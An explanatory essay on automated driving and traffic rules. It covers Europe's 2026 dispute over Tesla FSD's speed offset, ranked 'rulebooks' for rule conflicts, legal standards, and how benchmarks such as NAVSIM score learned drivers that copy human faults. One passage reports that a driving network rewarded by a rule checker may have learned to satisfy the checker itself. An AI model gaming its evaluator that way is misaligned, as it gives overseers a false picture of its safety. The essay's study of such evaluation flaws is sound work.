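In a 2009 review, Rune Elvik estimated the exponent n at about 4.1 for rural roads and freeways and 2.6 for urban roads, with a wide margin of error for the urban figure. A 10% increase in average speed would therefore mean about 48% more fatal crashes on rural roads and 28% more on urban ones. The model describes all the traffic on a road, so it can't give the risk to one car that goes faster than the rest.

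A single car on a fast, crowded highway may well be safer near the speed of the cars around it. That doesn't make it safer for everyone to go fast, since cars can also closely match each other's speed at the legal limit. On a city street where someone may step off the curb, the car's own speed matters most.

### Europe's dispute over the speed offset

In 2026, European regulators had to choose between these policies for Tesla's FSD. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says that European authorities must approve a car's systems before people can use them on the road, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks later. RDW was the first authority in Europe to approve FSD, on April 10, according to Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026). RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving. The driver can let go of the wheel but must be ready to steer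 at once, and the car's sensors check whether the driver is watching the road.

The approval relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe. The exemptions Tesla requested included the one for matching surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

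Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes two functions in the European version that can take the car above the speed limit. "Speed Offset" lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, and "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes the contextual function more narrowly, as adapting to other traffic when the limit the car has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.

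Traficom describes other cars as evidence of what the speed limit is, but under the wording of Tesla's request, they can be a reason to exceed a limit that the car has read correctly. Other cars' speed is also sometimes weak evidence of the limit. Suppose the software considers limits of 30 and 50 km/h equally likely, and the surrounding cars are doing 44. If drivers do about that speed on 40% of 30 km/h streets and 60% of 50 km/h streets, the probability that the limit is 50 rises only to 0.6. If the surrounding cars were doing 100, the software could safely conclude that it had misread a 30 sign.

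#### Sweden objects and Denmark replies

On April 30, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where EU member states vote on such approvals. It argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits", and that the committee should vote no unless Tesla removed the function. A different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote. It told Reuters in June that it was still working out its position, Claims Journal reports.

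The Danish road authority had just given FSD provisional approval. According to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026), Tanja Skyum-Nielsen, a team leader there, replied that FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is always fully responsible, including for keeping to the speed limit. Skyum-Nielsen added that drivers can easily adjust their speed while using such a system, as they can with cruise control. Torben Lund Kudsk of the Danish motorists' association FDM agreed that the driver is legally responsible but thought the function sent the wrong signal.

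The Swedish objection and the Danish reply can both be correct, because the first is about how fast the cars will go and the second is about who is to blame if they go too fast. Making the driver pay the fine does not protect a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car doing 45. Holding drivers responsible would reduce speeds only if they expected to be caught or felt bad about speeding, and the American surveys suggest that this often isn't enough.

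#### What Tesla's evidence covers

RDW checked Tesla's safety claims. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and a review of how Tesla had collected and analyzed its data. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent faults, but the distance is too short to reveal much about deaths. Dutch roads see roughly one death for every 200 million kilometers driven, so one would expect only about 0.1 deaths in 24 million. RDW doesn't explain whether speeding counts as a relevant incident.

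In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems because the system monitors drivers so strictly. In June, RDW gave the same reason for calling it "at least as safe". RDW did not compare FSD with and without the speed offset in either statement.

Tesla reports that North American cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Even if the benefit is real and just as large in Europe, it would be a good reason to approve FSD but not the offset. A regulator could approve FSD without the offset, as Sweden's transport administration had asked.

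In September, Tesla released a study that found its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively, according to Claims Journal. Tesla's approval dossier contains an analysis with a similar conclusion. Tesla took 708 random samples of European driving in which the contextual function had raised the car's maximum speed and the car was exceeding the detected limit. Removing low-speed samples left 680. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

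The analysis supports the claim that the car rarely outruns other traffic, but the way Tesla chose the samples makes this unsurprising. Each sample had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, going the same way. If the only other vehicle is just ahead in the same lane, the Tesla can't go faster for long without hitting it. The data exclude empty streets, where the car has to choose a speed without anyone to follow. The analysis also doesn't cover margins that a driver has set.

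It also doesn't separate samples where the detected limit was correct from those where it was wrong. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for limits that the system has misjudged. That may be what happened in some samples, and the car wasn't speeding. In others, the detected limit may have been right, and the Tesla was breaking the law along with the surrounding traffic. Checking the posted sign for each of the 680 samples would show how many belong to each group.

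#### From 50% to 10%

A week before the committee's October meeting, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road-safety organization, took up the Swedish objection. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on the Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions.

Reuters had reported that a vote could happen on October 6, but none took place. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, reports that the agenda allotted 25 minutes to further discussion and that the first chance to vote would be in December. On the same day, the German transport ministry said it would support approval if Tesla limited the offset to 10% and gave the system a less misleading name. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, reports that the ministry would allow some offset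 because going slightly over the speed limit can sometimes smooth traffic.

RDW then announced that it had approved changes to the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), the regulator said on November 3 that the maximum offset would fall from 50% to 10%. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the offset will return to 0% every time the car starts and that the other speed functions will be off by default.

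The table shows what the change means for stopping, with the same reaction time and braking as in the Brussels example.

| Posted limit | Stopping distance at the limit | With a 10% offset | With a 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 15 m (33 km/h) | 24 m (45 km/h) |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 32 m (55 km/h) | 52 m (75 km/h) |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 97 m (110 km/h) | 166 m (150 km/h) |

The new cap removes most of the extra distance, and the reset partly addresses the objection that drivers choose a margin once and forget it. But drivers can still turn on a function that is off by default. The car also calculates the 10% from the limit it identifies, which may be wrong. If it identifies a 30 km/h street as a 50 km/h one, as the test car in Brussels often did, the cap allows 55 km/h.

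The committee still hasn't voted. Two earlier meetings passed without a vote, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson told Reuters the next meeting would take place on December 15. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated December 1, says a vote is possible that day. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ten countries have already admitted the system individually, 凤凰网 reports, and Germany and Italy have said they support EU-wide approval. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and so would the national approvals based on it.

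### Writing the priorities down

A cap on one setting covers only one of the many conflicts a car encounters, so its engineers need a general way to decide which rule gives way. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed a method they call rulebooks in a 2019 paper.

A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule is a formula that gives a possible drive a score of 0 if it complies and a higher score the more serious the breach. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly, B breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly. Doing better on lower-ranked rules therefore never makes up for a worse breach of a higher-ranked one. In an ordinary reward function, by contrast, saving enough minutes can outweigh almost anything.

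The ranking can leave some rules unordered. A company might put pedestrians' safety above everything else without deciding whether blocking a bus lane is worse than blocking a driveway. Local engineers can decide that later for their own city, or add new rules at the bottom, without changing the existing priorities.

#### The truck beside the solid line

Take the broken-down truck again. It fills the car's lane on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A tow truck will arrive in 40 minutes. Suppose the rulebook has these rules, from the highest rank to the lowest:

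- Leave a safe gap to people and other vehicles. The score is the number of seconds by which the gap is too short.
- Keep off the sidewalk. The score is the number of seconds spent on it.
- Don't stay stuck behind a stationary obstacle for more than a minute. The score is the number of seconds over a minute.
- Don't cross a solid line. The score is 1 for each 10 seconds across it, or part of 10 seconds.
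- Drive in the style the passenger has chosen. The score is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

The passenger has chosen a gentle style, and an oncoming car is four seconds away.

| Plan | Gap | Sidewalk | Stuck | Line | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 | 0 | 2,340 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull out now | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive around on the empty sidewalk | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
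| Let the oncoming car pass, then go briskly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then go gently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The software compares the plans one rule at a time. The gap rule eliminates pulling out now, the sidewalk rule eliminates driving around on the sidewalk, and the rule about getting stuck eliminates waiting for the tow truck. The two remaining plans both cross the line for less than 10 seconds, so they tie on the line-crossing rule, and the software chooses between them based on the passenger's preferences. A passenger who chose a brisk style would get a brisk pass, but could not make the car pull out in front of the oncoming car.

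The car's behavior depends on how the engineers rank and define its rules. If the line rule ranked above the rule about getting stuck, the car would wait 40 minutes. If they replaced the one-minute rule with a general rule to save time, and ranked that above the line rule, the car would also cross the line to pass a slow tractor. They must define "stationary obstacle" carefully too, or the car will treat vehicles queuing at a red light as broken down.

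How finely each rule is scored matters as much as how the rules are ranked. Suppose the brisk pass takes 5 seconds across the line and the gentle one takes 7. If the line rule counted exact seconds, the brisk pass would win on that rule, whatever the passenger preferred. Two plans almost never tie on an exact measurement, so under a strict ranking with very fine scores, the lower rules almost never affect the choice. Counting in steps of 10 seconds would make these two passes tie, so the passenger's preference could count, but somebody has to choose the size of the steps.

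Some laws already include the exception. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if it is safe and necessary, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A British rulebook can include this exception in its line rule, so the car can pass the truck without breaking the law. Where the law has no such exception, the ranking makes the car break the law by design, which is a good reason for engineers to show the ranking to a regulator first.

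#### Rules a computer can check

Traffic codes are prose, so engineers must translate them before a computer can score a drive. Many use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or within a certain time. A stop-sign rule might read

always (the car crosses the stop line → its speed was 0 at some moment in the last 3 seconds)

where the arrow means "only if". A car that rolls across at 8 km/h breaks the rule. But a car that stopped behind another car, two lengths back, and then rolled over the line would pass, so the rule also has to specify where the car must stop. Writing the rule out exposes such gaps.

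In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues translated German highway rules in this way. Their safe-distance rule includes an exception that people take for granted. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the driver behind gets a few seconds to restore it and isn't at fault in the meantime.

Some versions of the logic also measure how far a drive stays within a rule or how far it breaks it. For a single speed limit, the measure is the limit minus the car's top speed during the drive. A car that reaches 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone gets −14, and one that reaches only 28 gets 2. The size of a negative result can serve as a rulebook's score for the breach.

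The logic doesn't help much with words such as "reasonable" or "careful", which are common in traffic codes. An engineer can translate them only by deciding what they mean in each situation. Judgments about pairs of drives, like those Helou and colleagues collected, could help with that decision, but a court might still disagree.

#### Where the speed dispute fits

The argument about matching traffic comes up again in a rulebook, because the ranking depends on what counts as safety. Almost everyone would rank avoiding crashes above obeying the speed limit. But suppose the engineers score the crash rule by estimated risk, and their software estimates that a car doing 30 among cars doing 44 is slightly more likely to be hit from behind. The top rule then makes the car speed up, and the speed limit has no effect, even if it ranks second. An error in the estimate could make the car speed on every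 busy street.

That is why it matters whether Solomon's curve holds on city streets. It also suggests scoring the crash rule by clear events, such as a gap too short to stop in, and leaving small statistical differences to the people who set the speed limit. The car could still speed up briefly to escape a truck about to hit it.

### What is left for the passenger

The passenger's settings belong at the bottom of a rulebook, where they decide only between plans that satisfy the higher-ranked rules equally well. This still leaves the passenger many choices, such as gentler acceleration, a longer gap to the car ahead, a quieter route or a speed below the limit, as long as the car doesn't hold up traffic unreasonably. Since people often prefer a car to drive more defensively than they do, many would never notice the limits.

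Some settings that look personal aren't, because they affect other people on the road. A passenger may see a shorter following distance as a matter of style, but the driver ahead experiences it as tailgating. The speed offset, unlike seat heating, also burdens people who didn't choose it.

A 10% offset is easy to write into a rulebook. On a 30 km/h street, the score for speeding stays at 0 up to 33 km/h, and the passenger or driver can choose any speed up to that. Part of the question for the committee in December is whether the driver should be allowed to use those extra 3 km/h. Police already allow small tolerances because speedometers and radar guns have errors. But those tolerances exist to avoid punishing people who meant to comply, and an offset lets a car use them up on purpose.

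### What the law asks of an automated car

Several legal standards set how well a car must drive, and they compare it with different kinds of driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, under which self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make the roads safer. Careful and competent driving is a higher standard than typical driving, since typical drivers are sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. British law already judges careless driving by what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and someone who did 44 mph in a 30 mph zone can't defend it by showing that everyone else did too.

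The Act also requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That allows rare mistakes, and perhaps passing a broken-down truck, but it would be hard to argue that it covers a car designed to speed on most streets.

The Act also limits how far a company can rely on the Danish reply. When an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The company behind the system is responsible for the car's speed, so it can't leave that choice to a supervising driver.

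The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, treat the two kinds of system separately. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without supervision. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver for deciding which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in. That driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

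Those numbers came from measurements of human drivers, but the driver in the model never looks at a phone, so the standard combines typical reflexes with ideal attention. At 50 km/h, such a driver travels 16 meters before the brakes come on. A computer can react faster, so it's debatable whether a collision that only a computer could have prevented should count as unpreventable.

Tesla requested its exemptions from Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. The regulation is written for cars with a responsible human at the wheel, so it mostly describes how the car and driver share the work and doesn't compare the system with a model driver. RDW and Tesla could therefore defend FSD by pointing to how closely it monitors its driver, an argument that wouldn't work for a car with no responsible driver.

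The United States has no comparable federal standard yet. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and tests to measure them before President Trump's current term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether a car meets them. The plan follows incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses.

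The agency's pass marks will determine whether the competencies describe typical or ideal driving, though a list of tests is more likely to describe a minimum. Stopping for a school bus is a good candidate for a test because nearly everyone agrees on what the car should do and a tester can see whether it did. Choosing a test for speed is harder. A tester could easily check whether a car keeps to the posted limit, but NHTSA leaves traffic law to the states, and a test of whether the car fits in with surrounding traffic might fail cars that obey the limit.

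## Scoring a learned driver without rewarding its copied faults

Engineers compare versions of a learned driver by running each one through thousands of recorded or simulated scenes and scoring it. Every score depends on a standard of correct driving. If that standard is what the recorded person did, a car that speeds the way people do will score higher than one that obeys the limit.

### Distance from the human's path

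The simplest score is displacement error, the distance between where the car planned to be and where the human driver was at the same moment. Engineers average it over the whole plan or measure it only at the end.

Suppose a recorded driver travels at a steady 44 km/h for eight seconds on an empty street with a 30 km/h limit. Three automated cars pass the same starting point, each at its own constant speed. Measured once a second, a car's average distance from the recorded driver's position, in meters, is 4.5 times the difference between their speeds in meters per second. For comparison, the last column scores each car by the rules of *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software. A car starts with 100 points and loses 20 for speeding for five seconds or more.

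| Car | Average displacement error | Error at the end | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 43 km/h, like the driver | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 80 |
| Does 30 km/h | 17.5 m | 31.1 m | 100 |
| Does 58 km/h | 17.5 m | 31.1 m | 80 |

The copy scores much better than the lawful car on displacement error but worse on the rule score. Displacement error also doesn't distinguish the lawful car from the one doing 58 km/h, because both differ from the driver's speed by 14 km/h. The rule score has a weakness too, since it deducts the same 20 points at 43 km/h and at 58 km/h.

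Displacement error is a poor guide even to how well a program drives in general. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 planning programs in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. They found almost no correlation between displacement error and nuPlan's closed-loop score, which grades a program's driving when the simulator carries out its decisions and it must continue from the resulting situation. They have not tested whether either measure predicts performance on real roads.

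### Realism scores

People who build simulated traffic want it to include the faults of real traffic. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores this kind of realism. Each entrant's model simulates a recorded scene many times, and it scores higher if the recorded behavior is more probable among its simulations, as measured by features such as speed and distance to other road users. If 71% of cars on a street speed, a model in which nobody speeds will score badly on that feature. This scoring makes sense for the simulated traffic that a new car must cope with, but not for the new car's own driving.

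Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the total score, and that labeling errors in the recordings create false collisions that still count. The challenge also scores only some of the road users in each scene. When *Beyond Simulation* (2025) also scored the ones that influence the car under test, some simulations that had looked good turned out worse.

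Driving in the recordings may also be calmer than in real traffic. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's dataset with separate recordings of robotaxis in Phoenix and found that Waymo's dataset had too few short following distances and sharp decelerations. The two sets come from different places and periods, which may explain part of the difference.

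### Rule-based scores, and what happens when the human broke the rule

NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses nuPlan's recordings, scores a four-second plan mostly by rules:

score = (product of four checks) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

The four checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running a red light. Each item is scored from 0 to 1. A 0 on any of the four checks makes the whole score 0, while failing only lane keeping lowers it by an eighth. Unlike nuPlan's closed-loop score, NAVSIM's formula has no term for the speed limit, so a car that copied the driver doing 44 would lose no points for its speed.

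The human driver still affects the result, because Cao and colleagues added a filter that ignores a penalty if the human broke the same rule in the same scene. They added it because the labels are sometimes wrong and because people sometimes have a good reason to break a rule, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle.

So using the filter means assuming that a person who fails a check was either mislabeled or justified, and that the same excuse covers whatever the car does in that scene. If the driver ran a red light while looking at a phone, a car that also runs it gets the same traffic-light score as one that stops. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

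The filter can also give a car a higher score for copying a worse fault. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car that travels less than 2 meters in an oncoming lane within a second gets 1 for driving direction, one that travels from 2 to 6 meters gets 0.5, and one that goes farther gets 0. The filter applies only when the human gets 0, so a car that exactly copies a driver who covered 5 meters gets 0.5, while one that copies a driver who covered 7 meters gets 1.

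*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the filter applies in NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes. The human driver failed at least one check in 12,576 of them (12.2%).

| Check | Scenes the human failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% |
| Driving direction | 876 | 0.8% |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% |
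| At-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% |
| Drivable area | 0 | 0% |

A driver fails lane keeping by staying more than half a meter from the center of the lane for two seconds. This is usually legal and may be a courtesy to a cyclist, so it would be wrong to conclude that people drive illegally an eighth of the time. The counts for collisions and leaving the road are probably too low, because the developers had tried to remove scenes in which the human scored badly. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes this screening, which used an older score without the lane-keeping and traffic-light checks.

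The filter also affects what planners learn. Guo and colleagues studied GTRS, a planner that chooses among 16,384 candidate paths after training on NAVSIM's scores for each one. Where the human failed a check, the training data marked every candidate as passing it. In the typical scene where the human failed the lane-keeping check, 14,391 of the candidates had actually failed it too. On new scenes like these, the trained planner ranked a path that kept its lane above one that didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 98% in similar scenes where the human had passed.

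When Guo and colleagues continued the training with the original marks, lane keeping in the affected scenes improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points, but the car's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next. The total score didn't clearly change, so an engineer who looked only at the total would have missed both effects.

Removing the filter would penalize cars for sensibly passing a broken-down truck. It would be better to leave a check out of the score when the human driver failed it, instead of awarding full marks, and to have people review the serious cases. Watching four seconds of each of the 2,156 traffic-light failures would take under two and a half hours.

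### How often people and learned drivers break the rules

Violation rates are far higher in some places. For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used drones to film six intersections in four Chinese cities for 22.8 hours. Software that compared each vehicle's path with the map and the signals put the rate of red-light running at 18.06% at one intersection in Chongqing and 14.04% at another. At a third Chongqing intersection, 52.86% of vehicles crossed a solid line before reaching the stop line, compared with 20.98% in Tianjin. A network trained to clone this traffic would have many violations in its training data.

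Learned drivers also break rules in ways that people rarely do. Latent TransFuser, a planner trained on real recordings, left the drivable area in about a fifth of the recorded scenes in NAVSIM's hardest test. The drivers in the training scenes never did. The screening may account for some of that difference, but the planner probably didn't copy this fault from them.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four learned drivers in the CARLA simulator. The worst results were 2.89 red-light violations per kilometer for one driver and 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometer for another. Most of the red-light violations happened when the light had been red for a while, which doesn't look like the human habit of hurrying through a changing light.

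A copied fault is easier to trace when the demonstrator is a program. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a network to imitate a programmed driver in CARLA. They checked the network against three rules based on Britain's Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way. The network broke them in 7.07% of samples. On icy roads, it drove at a safe speed only 43.6% of the time. They attribute this to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules.

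The network had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians, so engineers should report each rule separately. Further training with a reward for following the rules cut violations to 2.41% and, with the best method, eliminated the failures to give way. But the same checker supplied the reward and the final score, so the network may partly have learned to satisfy the checker. Geng and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored their planner with the constraint it was built to satisfy.

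### Where rule checkers go wrong

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that always drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users. In one version of NAVSIM's software, it scored 79.6, higher than the 74.0 for a replay of the human driving.

The cause was a numerical fault in the step that turns a planned path into simulated motion. It moved the cars off the road, typically by 7 kilometers for the human replay and 68 for the blind program. The human replay therefore failed nearly every check of road position and direction, so the filter also excused the blind program's failures on those checks. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the human replay scored 88.9 and the blind program 13.3. On a smaller set of scenes, they left the filter on and replaced only the faulty calculation,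 which returned the blind program to last place. They recommend running a blind program through any such benchmark before trusting its rankings.

The fault doesn't explain the 12.2% of training scenes, because Guo and colleagues found no human replay there that strayed even 20 meters from its recorded path. But they found a related problem when they recalculated the training marks on a newer Intel processor. None of 4,992 scenes matched the published marks exactly, and about half the entries differed in the typical scene, because the processor had selected a different version of a standard mathematics library. With the older version, 4,991 scenes matched.

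A checker can also mislabel driving because its input data are wrong, even when its calculations are correct. Li and colleagues warn that their violation labels inherit errors in the map, signal timing and vehicle tracking, and they have not yet done a large manual audit. Where drivers may turn right on red, a checker must account for that exception or it will count legal turns as violations.

Dagda and colleagues' checker uses an image-reading model to detect whether a pedestrian is waiting. If the model misses the pedestrian, the checker doesn't apply the rule and records no violation. The test for giving way also checks for braking, so a car that was already going slowly enough could fail it. Dagda and colleagues chose the numerical thresholds themselves, since much of the Highway Code's advice on speed has no numbers.

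Small error rates in the checker matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of drivers run a certain red light, and the checker catches them all but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. About half of the drivers it flags will have done nothing wrong. A policy that never runs the light would still appear to have a violation rate of 2%.

### Four tests that a copied fault should not survive

A total score can't show why a car drove as it did. Engineers can learn more by testing the car with people and in places that were not in the training data, and by changing one thing at a time.

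| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out whole drivers | What the model calls shared predicts new drivers about as well as familiar ones | It predicts only the drivers in the training data |
| Leave out whole places | A universal rule still holds, and a local one needs only a few local recordings | The car confidently applies one city's custom in another |
| Change only the posted limit or sign | On an open road, the car's speed or route follows the new sign | It drives as before |
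| Change only the passenger's setting | The style changes, but the required safety margins hold | A brisk setting takes the car closer to other people |

#### Leave out whole drivers

If engineers divide recordings at random, clips of the same driver end up in both the training and the test sets. A model that has memorized personal habits will then seem to have found a shared rule. Engineers should keep all of a driver's clips in the same set, as Morales and Ferreri did with pairs of drivers in their office corridor.

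Evaluators should also look at each new driver separately. Suppose a model predicts that everyone leaves cyclists 1.5 meters, and it is right on 80% of passes. If each of ten new drivers leaves that gap about 80% of the time, a shared cause is a good explanation. If eight always leave it and two never do, the model may have learned a common individual preference.

Passing the test doesn't prove that there is a norm, since a pothole also affects drivers outside the training data. The test also requires knowing who is driving. A drone tracks a vehicle only while it is in view, so the same commuter may appear in the training data on Monday and the test data on Tuesday.

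#### Leave out whole places

Observing drivers in one place isn't enough to learn what is normal elsewhere, even within China. When drivers in Changchun turned in front of an oncoming vehicle, the median gap they accepted was 3.6 seconds. At one intersection in Chongqing, it was 7.55 seconds. A car that learned in Changchun and treated 3.6 seconds as normal everywhere would alarm drivers in Chongqing.

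The difference may come from the road rather than custom, though. Li and colleagues think accepted gaps depend on layout, visibility and room to maneuver, and they have few examples from that Chongqing intersection. Changchun and Tianjin make a better comparison because both intersections are right-angled and their central areas are almost the same size. The median gap in Tianjin was still 5.1 seconds, but Tianjin has many more motorcycles and bicycles, which could make drivers wait longer.

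The held-out places also need to differ from the training places in their driving conventions. Geng and colleagues trained a planner on German intersections and tested it on German highways and roundabouts. That was a hard test of new road layouts, but it couldn't show whether the planner would wrongly apply German conventions in other countries.

#### Change only the posted limit or sign

An engineer can run the same simulated street three times, with a clear road ahead and speed limits of 20, 30 and 50. If the car does 44 every time, it is probably setting its speed by the street's appearance. The engineer should change the limit on the map along with the sign, because otherwise the runs test how the car handles conflicting limits. A model of human traffic should instead respond to a new limit only as much as real drivers do, which may be very little.

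*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of this kind, with 34 types of sign placed on real street layouts from Moscow. A car passed only if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination, so a car that complied by standing still failed. Standard planners passed only 2.9% to 9.0% of the time, but they had no direct access to the signs, so these scores are weak evidence about whether they would obey signs they could detect. One of them improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after Smirnova and colleagues gave it the signs as input and trained it on lawful drives.

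A harmless edit is a useful comparison because some cars react to any change in the picture. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) edited camera images either by removing a pedestrian, which should change the car's plan, or by altering the light, which shouldn't. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of images after the removal, and in 89.9% after the lighting change, so both edits mostly worked. To test the response to a speed limit, an engineer could change the number on the sign in one edit and the color of a parked car in the other, then use a separate sign reader to confirm that the new number is legible.

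#### Change only the passenger's setting

For this test, the engineer runs identical scenes on the calmest and briskest settings. The brisk car may accelerate harder and change lanes more often, and the calm one may leave extra room. Neither should leave less than the minimum gap or exceed the permitted speed. If the car drives the same way on both settings, the margins are safe but the setting doesn't work.

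Testing a driver only in easy scenes won't reveal much. In Li and colleagues' tests, one rule-based driver collided in 3.0% of ordinary scenes but in 63.4% of scenes where another road user had been hidden from view. Both figures are probably inflated because the recorded traffic couldn't react, but the difference shows how much the collision rate depends on the choice of scenes.

The engineer should compare the smallest gap in each run as well as the average. Suppose the calm car always stays 2 seconds behind the car ahead, while the brisk one spends half its time at 3 seconds and half at 1. Both average 2 seconds, but the brisk car tailgates for half the drive.
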